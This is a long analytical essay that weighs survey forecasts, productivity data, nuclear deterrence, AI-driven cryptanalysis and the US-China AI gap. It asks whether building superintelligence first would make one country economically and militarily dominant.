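Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists (27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public for detailed predictions about the American economy (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 2026). The survey took eight hours on average.

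Everyone read descriptions of three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is a collaborator. It can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that a human driver can.
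- **Rapid:** AI can compete with the best human minds and surpass them. It shortens years of research to months or days, no freelance programmer can outperform it, and robots do housework faster and more reliably than most people.

The economists gave the slow scenario a 39 per cent chance on average, the moderate one 47 per cent and the rapid one 14 per cent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 per cent and the public 18 per cent. Respondents then forecast average yearly growth in two periods, first on everything they believed and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario had come true. These are the medians:

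| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect growth of 2.0 per cent in the medium run and 1.7 per cent in the long run, so even the overall figure of 2.5 per cent is fairly optimistic. The paper's summary figure of "around 4%" for rapid progress covers all the experts. The economists alone gave 3.5 per cent for the late 2040s. In their median forecasts, growth had a one-in-ten chance of being 1 per cent or less and the same chance of being 7 per cent or more.

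The economists gave slow adoption, an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of power, chips and data centres as the main reasons for their modest forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, reports that some also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth of 10 per cent or more. The respondents with the highest forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all of this.

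The survey suggests that understanding how fast AI is improving would not be enough to make economists agree with people who expect superintelligence soon, although those people often assume it would. Karger and colleagues attributed only 0.3 per cent of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 to disagreement about how capable AI will be, and 16 per cent to disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy. Nearly all the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. In February 2026 the LEAP expert panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this survey's respondents had, yet its economic forecasts were almost the same. However, two people could picture quite different AI when they read the same scenario, and the method would count some of that difference as disagreement about economics.

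The sample has weaknesses too. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only about 3 per cent finished the survey. Only two of the economists came from the group the study classed as well known. The survey also prominently displayed graphs of past growth, which may have drawn answers towards the historical average.

### Was the rapid scenario superintelligence?

The survey's rapid scenario mostly describes AI that is less capable than superintelligence. Its AI can write a novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and manage a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Those are the standards of top human professionals, which a superintelligence would far exceed. People also still set the "high-level vision". The scenario comes closest to superintelligence in research, where AI does years of work in days. It also includes robots, which the definition of superintelligence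 doesn't require because it concerns only cognitive tasks.

The rapid scenario is therefore closer to AGI with excellent robots. The forecasts also don't specify what happens to AI after 2030. An economist answering for 2045–49 could assume that AI had stayed at the 2030 level or had improved for another fifteen years, and these assumptions should lead to different growth rates. The economists weren't asked about superintelligence, so it is wrong to cite 3.5 per cent as their forecast for it.

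The survey is still awkward for people who predict explosive growth, because their argument seems to require only AI and robots that could do nearly all work, not superintelligence. Part of the gap between the forecasts may come from different assumptions about what AI will cost. The survey's scenario counts AI as able to do a job if it costs no more than a human professional, while Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation depends on AI workers being very cheap. An AI paralegal that cost as much every year as a human one would meet the first condition but be far too expensive for the second. The other part is a real dispute about whether capable machines will be built and used in large numbers within a few years. The AI specialists, who know the technology best, forecast faster growth than the economists, but their median of 5.3 per cent is much closer to the economists' forecast than to 30 per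 cent.

### What the figures show so far

AI's clearest effect on the American economy is a construction boom. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates the boom's effects using the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP. He estimates that this raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because he assumes that about three-quarters of the extra spending went on imports. The rise in share prices that came with the boom also encouraged people to spend. He estimates that the extra investment and higher share prices together raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and cut unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

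These gains come from building data centres rather than using them, and would largely reverse if the boom ended. Builders' wages count towards GDP even if the finished data centre is never used. Furman leaves out any productivity gains, describing the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

Productivity is the better test, and it has been growing well. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. According to *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (Mutikani, 2026), the first estimate was 3.6 per cent, and quarterly figures vary a lot. Productivity was 2.4 per cent higher than a year earlier, though in manufacturing it fell slightly. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, faster than the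 1.5 per cent of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2 per cent since 1947.

Economists disagree about how much of the improvement in US productivity growth is due to AI. Federal Reserve staff attribute very little of it to AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that most of the improvement came before generative AI had spread, though they expect AI's effects to become large in time. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that a few industries account for most of the national gain and differences in AI use explain little of it. By contrast, the economics blogger aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, now sees signs of AI's effect in the national figures, having changed position in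 March 2026 after a large upward revision to the official data.

Low use of AI would explain a small effect. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, reports that about 18 per cent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. A survey of executives suggests higher adoption, but Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describe it as widespread but shallow. The executives also believed AI had raised productivity more than their firms' own figures showed. An accountant who uses a chatbot to polish e-mails counts as a user, but that use reveals little about the effect AI would have if it kept the accounts.

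The national figures so far show that AI has not transformed the American economy, but they don't show what superintelligence would do. They also include no comparison between the United States and countries that use AI without building it, which is needed to test whether the country that builds superintelligence would become much richer than others.

### Who would collect the gains?

Suppose a Spanish insurance company pays $5 million a year to have people process its claims, and an American company offers an AI that does the work equally well for $1 million. If the insurer accepts, $1 million a year goes to the United States and the other $4 million stays in Spain, as profit for the insurer or lower premiums for its customers. If no other company sold anything similar, the American company could charge $4.5 million, and nearly all the gain would go to the United States. So how much richer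 the country that builds superintelligence becomes relative to others depends heavily on whether its AI companies face competition, including from abroad.

Some of the American company's revenue would leave the country again. The company has to buy chips and servers, many of them foreign, and Furman's estimates show how much difference that can make. It may also have foreign shareholders, who would receive part of the profits.

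Past technologies give some reason to expect users of AI to do well. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, cites studies that found large benefits to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access. People outside the United States also use American search engines and e-mail, often without paying. But AI could be different if it replaces workers. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021 that AI would concentrate profits in a few very successful firms in the richest countries. It could also prevent poorer countries from growing by exporting goods made with cheap labour, as many have done. For example, companies would have little reason to open garment factories in Dhaka if robots in Ohio could sew as cheaply.

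The country's government would have to collect some of the gains before it could spend them. Governments now raise much of their revenue from taxes on wages, and workers' share of income is already shrinking. In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7 per cent of non-farm business output, the lowest share since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' records began in 1947. In the survey's rapid scenario, the median economist expected labour's share of the economy to fall from about 55 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent by 2050, and the median AI specialist expected 40 per cent. A government could tax profits and computing instead, but companies can move both abroad more easily than workers can move. Economists also expected the richest tenth of American households to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050 in that scenario, up from 71 per cent in 2023, so a country could become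 much richer in total while most of its voters noticed little improvement.

A government might try to keep the gains at home by refusing to let other countries use its AI, but it would lose the revenue from selling to them and might fail anyway. Britain tried something similar in the Industrial Revolution, when it banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. From the 1780s to the 1840s, people smuggled out machines and blueprints and skilled workers left illegally, and Britain finally repealed the laws.

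If growth did become explosive, even a short delay before rivals copied the technology would be valuable to the country that built it. Suppose one country grows at 30 per cent a year while its rival continues at 2.5 per cent, until the rival adopts the technology and also grows at 30 per cent. A one-year delay would make the first country's economy about 27 per cent larger relative to its rival's than it was before. A country growing at 3.5 per cent would need 25 years to gain as much on a rival growing at 2.5 per cent. A five-year delay would more than triple the size of the first country's economy relative to its rival's.

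## Would it give one country military dominance?

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and nobody has ever conquered one of them. A country that became much richer than its rivals could buy more tanks and aircraft, but it would still risk losing its cities if it invaded a nuclear power. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that superintelligence would remove even this obstacle. Written out as premises, the argument has four steps:

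1. A superintelligence would amount to billions of scientists, each cleverer than any human, and would take military technology through decades of progress in a few years.
2. The country that owned it would turn these inventions into working weapons before its rivals could.
3. A lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology wins wars easily, as the American-led coalition showed against Iraq in 1991.
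4. A larger lead would defeat nuclear deterrents too.

Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would give a country complete military dominance, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast. He acknowledges that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical difficulties would slow progress. He says least about how inventions would become weapons, apart from predicting that robot factories would build billions of drones.

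### From research to weapons

Missile submarines show how badly faster research could upset military plans. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times as fast. By 2040 the technology would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first went to sea, the technology for finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected it to reach by the time the class retired. Submarines are also slow to replace. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first Columbia began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century.

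The tenfold figure is a supposition, and Pruet and colleagues say nobody has a sound way to project how much AI will speed up science. But the sensing problem is real. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it. Superconducting sensors can detect very small disturbances, but they only work when extremely cold. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make the sensors easier to use at sea. As of February 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

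Even with a perfect sensor design, a country would have to build and deploy enough sensors to find an enemy's submarines. The oceans cover about 360 million square kilometres. A sensor that could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away would cover about 314 square kilometres, so covering all the oceans would take more than a million sensors. An attacker could use fewer by following submarines out of port, but would have to track all the submarines at once.

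Other weapons face the same bottleneck. If a new missile takes six years to design and another six to build, test and train with, designing it instantly would only halve the time. Robot factories might shorten the rest, but they would have to be built first.

People and organisations also cause delays. James Fearon, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), points out that even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, thousands of decisions remain about how to build it and fight with it. The people who make those decisions have different goals and knowledge. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared forces that can't absorb it to someone at a feast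 with a wired jaw. A government could avoid some of these delays by letting AI make the decisions, if it trusted the AI enough.

Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so a program that breaks into an air-defence network is ready to use once it works and can be copied in seconds. Better planning could also give a country a sudden advantage with the weapons it already has. Pruet and colleagues describe traps that look attractive at first and turn out badly several moves later, such as a lightly defended port that a fleet can take easily but can't keep supplied. If one side's AI can plan eight moves ahead and the other's only five, the first can set a trap that closes on the seventh move and the second won't see it. Adding compute makes little difference until it extends an AI's planning past the seventh move. This kind of foresight has limits. Fearon notes that a general can choose between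 lines of attack by tossing a coin in private, and no AI could predict the choice before the order went out.

Superintelligence could plausibly make research much faster, at least in fields where a computer can do most of the work. The claim that this would give one country dominant weapons is much weaker outside software, because the country's lead would have to last until its factories had built the weapons.

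### What the Gulf War shows

In 1991 Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition beat it in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner cites 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and 31 lost tanks against more than 3,000. He credits guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

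This is good evidence that better technology can defeat a large army with few casualties. But the coalition had spent years buying these weapons and training with them, and its aircraft had bombed the Iraqis for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The war shows the value of a lead in weapons that soldiers already know how to use, which is worth more than a lead in designs. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. And the coalition aimed only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, so Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

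Governments commit only part of their strength to most wars. The United States had better technology than the Taliban in every respect and spent about $2.3 trillion on the war in Afghanistan. It withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban returned to power. American forces could have destroyed far more than they did, but that would not have produced a government that Afghans were willing to defend. The Taliban also cared more about who ruled Afghanistan than American voters did.

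Superintelligence might weaken this objection. If robots did the patrolling and no soldiers died, voters might tolerate an occupation for decades. No one knows whether robots could also win over the population.

Better technology may not favour attackers, either. Drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, but they also helped Ukraine hold off Russia. Fearon guesses that AGI will favour defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to cross ground in view of the other side's improved sensors. But Fearon thinks that if only one side had AGI, using it to disable the other side's communications while protecting its own could greatly strengthen an attack, at least for a while.

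### What would have to fail for nuclear deterrence to fail

Sam Winter-Levy, a security analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on even the most technologically advanced states. A country can deter attack with a secure second-strike force, a nuclear arsenal from which enough weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. Countries build one by hiding and scattering their weapons in submarines, on lorries, in aircraft and underground.

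North Korea shows how strong nuclear deterrence is. It has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Before 1945 a country that small would have needed a powerful ally. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI would not enable a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

To disarm such a rival, an attacker would have to find all its submarines, which is hard for the reasons above. The rival could also move them inland. Fearon repeats a suggestion that, if submarines became easy to detect in the oceans, the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior and Russia could keep its own in Lake Baikal, where enemy ships couldn't reach them.

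Missile launchers carried on lorries are hard to hit because they can move while an attacking missile is in flight. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time a lorry travelling at 40 kilometres an hour can get 20 kilometres away, so it could be anywhere within an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. The attacker would need to track it continuously and steer the missile towards it. If the defender had ten convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker would need eleven times as many warheads. Aschenbrenner expects AI to solve the tracking problem with better sensors, or to send millions of mouse-sized drones to sabotage the weapons. Fearon cites work by Edward Geist of RAND, who thinks that combining the data from all those sensors may be beyond any computer if the defender uses enough decoys.

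The attacker could instead try to shoot down whatever the defender launched. Aschenbrenner points to April 2024, when Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 Iranian drones and missiles. At that rate, three of 300 nuclear warheads would get through. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for each missile, which might stop those three. But nuclear bombs don't have to arrive by missile. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it was worried about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a desperate government could smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

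Attacking the command system looks easier, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at hacking. The usual defence is to keep the system off outside networks, and Fearon suggests using printed tables of random codes for messages that must go by radio. Some countries have also planned for losing their commanders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if the government no longer exists. Cutting communications would probably work only for a time, so the attacker would also need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

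All of this would have to work at the same moment. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which takes the threat seriously, adds that an attacker must also stop the defender from launching as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. Suppose the defender has 200 weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it is 82 per cent. In reality the chances are linked, because a flaw shared by all the launchers might let the attacker disable every one, while a single mistaken assumption in the attacker's plan might leave them all intact. The attacker could not find out in advance, because only a real attack would test the whole plan.

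However, Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that an attacker doesn't have to destroy every warhead if it can also intercept those that survive. If a strike destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, 30 would remain, and defences that stopped 90 per cent of those would let three through. Fearon mostly considers the disarming strike and the perfect shield separately, which makes each look more hopeless than a combination of imperfect versions would be. But three warheads could still destroy three cities, and no leader could be sure beforehand that 30 wouldn't get through. Winter-Levy and the analyst Nikita Lalwani think most leaders would refuse to strike without complete certainty, according to *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of their interview.

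The main dispute is over how quickly the defender could respond. AI Frontiers argues that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures in time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could open periods of vulnerability. Many countermeasures use existing technology, and a country can make decoys and disconnect computers without any AI, though digging new tunnels takes years. The attacker has far more to build, including a worldwide network of sensors and a missile shield. These differences favour the defender unless the attacker has a long lead and its industry is growing explosively. Small arsenals such as North Korea's would be in danger well before Russia's.

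A country could also coerce a nuclear-armed rival without disabling its deterrent. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a method it calls escalation management, in which the stronger country makes a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war. First it might close a strait to the rival's navy, then search the rival's merchant ships, then seize an uninhabited island. Fearon compares disputes between nuclear powers to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A superintelligence might be very good at judging how much risk the other side would accept. But a government that believed its survival was at stake would accept more risk than one that only wanted more influence. The stronger country could therefore win islands and trade concessions from a nuclear power this way, but probably could not make it surrender.

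### The American nuclear monopoly

One country has had a revolutionary weapon to itself before. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, and communists seized power in Czechoslovakia. In June 1948 Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin, where American troops were stationed, and the United States flew in food and coal.

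Winter-Levy and Lalwani attribute US restraint during its atomic monopoly to ethical, political and normative constraints. Another reason was practical, since in 1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs, which might not have stopped the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe. The monopoly gave it less of an advantage than it seemed to until factories had produced the weapons in quantity.

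Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that superintelligence would give a country options at every level of force, which would make its threats easier to believe. An atomic bomb could destroy Moscow, but it was no use for reopening a road to Berlin. A country with superintelligence might be able to shut down the blockading army's radios, bribe its officers, or clear the road with drones that killed nobody.

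That is a good reply to the comparison with the bomb, and it makes coercion in lesser disputes seem more likely. It gives less support to the claim of complete dominance, because each of these tools would still have to work against an opponent that could respond. Today's main rivals could also escalate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1948.

### Wonder weapons and other dangers

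RAND has placed military dominance among several ways in which AGI could threaten a country. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked a Senate subcommittee to imagine that a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of people, at the touch of a button. The five problems, which Mitre had set out with Joel Predd, are that AGI might:

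- give a large first-mover advantage through the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons"
- shift the global balance of power more broadly
- enable people without expertise to make weapons of mass destruction
- lead to artificial entities that act on their own and threaten global security
- make relations between states less stable

Only wonder weapons and the shift in the balance of power could give one country dominance, and the shift might fall well short of it. The other three could hurt the country that built the AGI as much as its rivals. For example, even an impenetrable missile shield would not protect a country from a contagious virus that a small cult had learned to make from a chatbot. Fearon thinks wonder weapons and a systemic shift are too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race, and worries more about terrorists and about propaganda that destroys trust within societies.

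A decisive strategic advantage, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses the term, has to hold "across all levers of power" and last indefinitely. A country that could sink every enemy ship, but still had to bargain over trade and lost its edge after five years, would not have one. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, because the expected harm from retaliation would have to fall below a disastrous level. They cite a forthcoming paper by Coates, who thinks that being the only country with powerful AI is unlikely to bring such an advantage.

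Governments may act on the fear that a rival will become dominant, even if dominance is impossible. A country that expected to lose its deterrent might attack first. Patell and Guest hope the United States could reduce this danger by showing that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. Horowitz (2026) expects nuclear states to be less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation if they are confident their weapons would survive an attack.

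### The evidence from cryptography

The most direct evidence that AI can produce strategic capabilities comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Phones use digital signatures to check that software updates come from the manufacturer. Large enough quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break most signature schemes now in use, and HAWK was a candidate to replace them. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years at NIST, the American standards agency.

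HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the grid would permit an attack, but had not established whether anyone could find one. Claude Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this reduced the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, which would remove much of its appeal. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

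Nobody was using HAWK, so the attack exposed no secrets. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave the American government an advance copy. But the attack shows that AI can do original research in a field that intelligence agencies care about, at a price almost any government with a comparable model could afford.

The result was also easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code against a weakened version of HAWK and see within hours whether it recovers the keys. Anthropic's other main result was harder to verify. Claude spent a week improving an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and made the attack 200 to 800 times faster, though still far from practical. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. An AI's plan for disabling a rival's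 missiles would be even harder to verify, because armed forces couldn't try it out first.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had promptly told the American government, but they named no algorithms publicly and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's new post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. NIST had named no algorithms either, and Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, noted that academic cryptographers had mostly kept quiet. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much an attacker could read or forge.

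*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency responded to the findings on 2 December by urging operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. In February, Pruet and colleagues had listed code-breaking among the advances that could upset deterrence, because a country that can't trust its own messages may misread an attack or start one by mistake. Less than a year later, AI had produced an advance of that kind without a new factory or weapon. This supports the premise that AI can speed up militarily important research.

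These discoveries are not evidence of national dominance, partly because two American companies made them separately. A third company or a foreign intelligence service may be able to make them too. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote in their announcement that "American labs are not the only research labs". Secrecy has given only a temporary advantage in this field before. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key, and kept it secret, but researchers elsewhere published the idea years later.

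A weakness also becomes less useful to attackers when potential victims know about it. American, British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies publicly urged everyone to switch to post-quantum cryptography, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). Chinese officials and American banks can both read that advice and use the new standards. The United States had good reason to give the warning, because attackers could use the same weaknesses against its own networks.

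The American government may still have gained something, because it learned of the weaknesses before the public did and other countries will take time to replace their systems. If the weaknesses affect encryption as well as signatures, an agency that knew how to exploit them might also read messages it had intercepted and stored years ago. That could be valuable intelligence, but winning a war also takes force. The Allies read much of Germany's encrypted radio traffic during the Second World War, and their armies still had to fight their way into Germany.

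## Would the first country to build it stay ahead?

Since 2023 the most capable AI model has always been American. The best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI's capabilities index. Seven months is not long enough to build a missile shield or a fleet of robot factories. People who expect the first country with superintelligence to dominate the rest need a reason to think that its lead would last longer, or that a few months would matter far more than they do now.

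### Four months at ten times the speed

Suppose an American company builds an AI on 1 January that can do all its AI research, and a Chinese company does the same on 1 May. At the ordinary pace of progress, the Chinese company stays four months behind. But if the American company works ten times as fast from January, it will have made 40 months of ordinary progress by the time the Chinese company builds its AI. GPT-4 was the best model available 40 months before December 2026, so the gap between the companies would be about as large as the gap between GPT-4 and today's models.

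The size of the lead after that depends mostly on the Chinese company. The table gives it in months of ordinary progress.

| What happens | Lead on 1 May | Lead on 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company ever speeds up | 4 | 4 |
| The Chinese company also works ten times as fast from May | 40 | 40 |
| It works only five times as fast, because it has fewer chips | 40 | 70 |
| Both work ten times as fast, but run out of improvements after 60 months of ordinary progress | 40 | 0 |
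| The Chinese company steals the American model on 1 May, then keeps pace | 0 | 0 |

Even when the lead stays at 40, the Chinese company is only four calendar months behind, so by 1 September it has everything the American company had on 1 May. The American company would have to use those four months to do something the Chinese company could not later undo.

For the lead to last, the speed-up also has to be sudden. If AI's help with research grows gradually, a company whose AI is four months behind gets only somewhat less help. The leader's discoveries must also not leak, its rival must not have more chips, and software must still have a lot of room to improve. The factor of ten is also an assumption. At METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic, a four-month lead would grow to less than eight months.

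### What widens a lead and what closes it

Apart from self-acceleration, the leader's main advantage is compute. A company with twice the chips can run twice as many automated researchers, and more experiments for them to learn from. Having customers also helps. If a million programmers use a company's coding agent, the company can see how they correct the agent's mistakes, which gives it data that a rival with no customers lacks.

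Secrecy has been a less reliable way to keep a lead. When OpenAI released a preview of its o1 model in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had trained the model to reason. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and explained how it was trained. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that o1 led Epoch AI's index for just over three months, the longest of any model since GPT-4. The leading model has changed 17 times since February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. All of those models were American, so a country's lead can be much steadier than any one company's.

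Companies can copy from a stronger model even when its developer hasn't published its methods. In distillation, a company asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic says it has traced such campaigns to Chinese companies, but nobody outside those companies knows how much the campaigns helped. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on one popular index since about autumn 2025, despite having less compute. Distillation might explain this, but so might the fact that following others is easier than discovering what works first.

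Stealing a trained model would be quicker still, because it consists of numbers, called weights, that can be copied. Kimi K3, released in July 2026 by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which at one byte each would fit on a portable hard drive. The thief would still need thousands of chips to use the model for research, and people who knew how to build the next one. Those people can also move between countries. The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford University's annual AI Index (reported in The Next Web, 2026), so fewer of them are bringing their ideas to American companies.

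Many developers, most of them Chinese, publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. A country that has never trained a model can therefore use one that is a few months behind the best, if it has the chips to run it.

Most of these routes depend on the leader selling its best model or publishing its ideas. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. The distinction also matters if an American company speeds up in secret, because nobody can distil a model that is not on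 sale. The lead might then grow well beyond seven months, though China would also have much more reason to steal.

### How far behind are China's models?

The measured gap between a Chinese model and the American frontier can depend on who chooses the tests. In April 2026 CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, estimated that China's DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On the tests in DeepSeek's own report, it was about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them were not public, which makes them harder to train for. DeepSeek's model scored 74 per cent on a well-known public programming test, and the best American model scored 81. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, the scores were 44 and 78.

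The arrival of Kimi K3 reopened the argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that American officials had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months and suggested that this cushion might have collapsed. These are the main estimates:

| Model and method | Months behind | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models, Epoch AI's index | 7 on average | since 2023 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | about 8 | April 2026 |
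| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's tests | about 2 | April 2026 |
| Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3, scaling01's estimate of its score on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | July 2026 |

Most of the disagreement about Kimi K3 comes from differences between the indexes. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of short programming tasks and tests of AI agents, which Kimi K3 is very good at. Epoch AI's index accounts for each test's difficulty, so it gives more credit for success on hard tests.

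All of these figures measure how long ago an American model was as good as the Chinese one is now. The dominance claim depends more on how long China will take to match the best American model. scaling01 extends the trends to estimate when a Chinese model will equal Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview of April 2026. The central estimates fall between December 2026 and March 2027, a gap of roughly nine to 11 months. Anthropic's staff had also been using a version of Mythos six weeks before the announcement, so comparing released models reveals little about what either country has in private.

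Models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in the skills that matter most to a military. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing bodies, measured how well models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control of the program in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

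News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, put it at about 3 per cent in October. These percentages can't be converted into months, because the last three points on a test might take three weeks or a year, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

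### How far behind is China in compute?

China is much further behind in chips. Segal puts the United States' share at 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent in May 2025, but these figures cover only AI supercomputers that researchers could find in public sources. A Chinese company that fears sanctions has good reason not to publicise its supercomputers, so China's actual share may be higher.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of a campus in Inner Mongolia built by Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use. They then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that about 113,000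 chips were in operation, with the combined speed of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The 90 per cent interval is 36,000 to 141,000.

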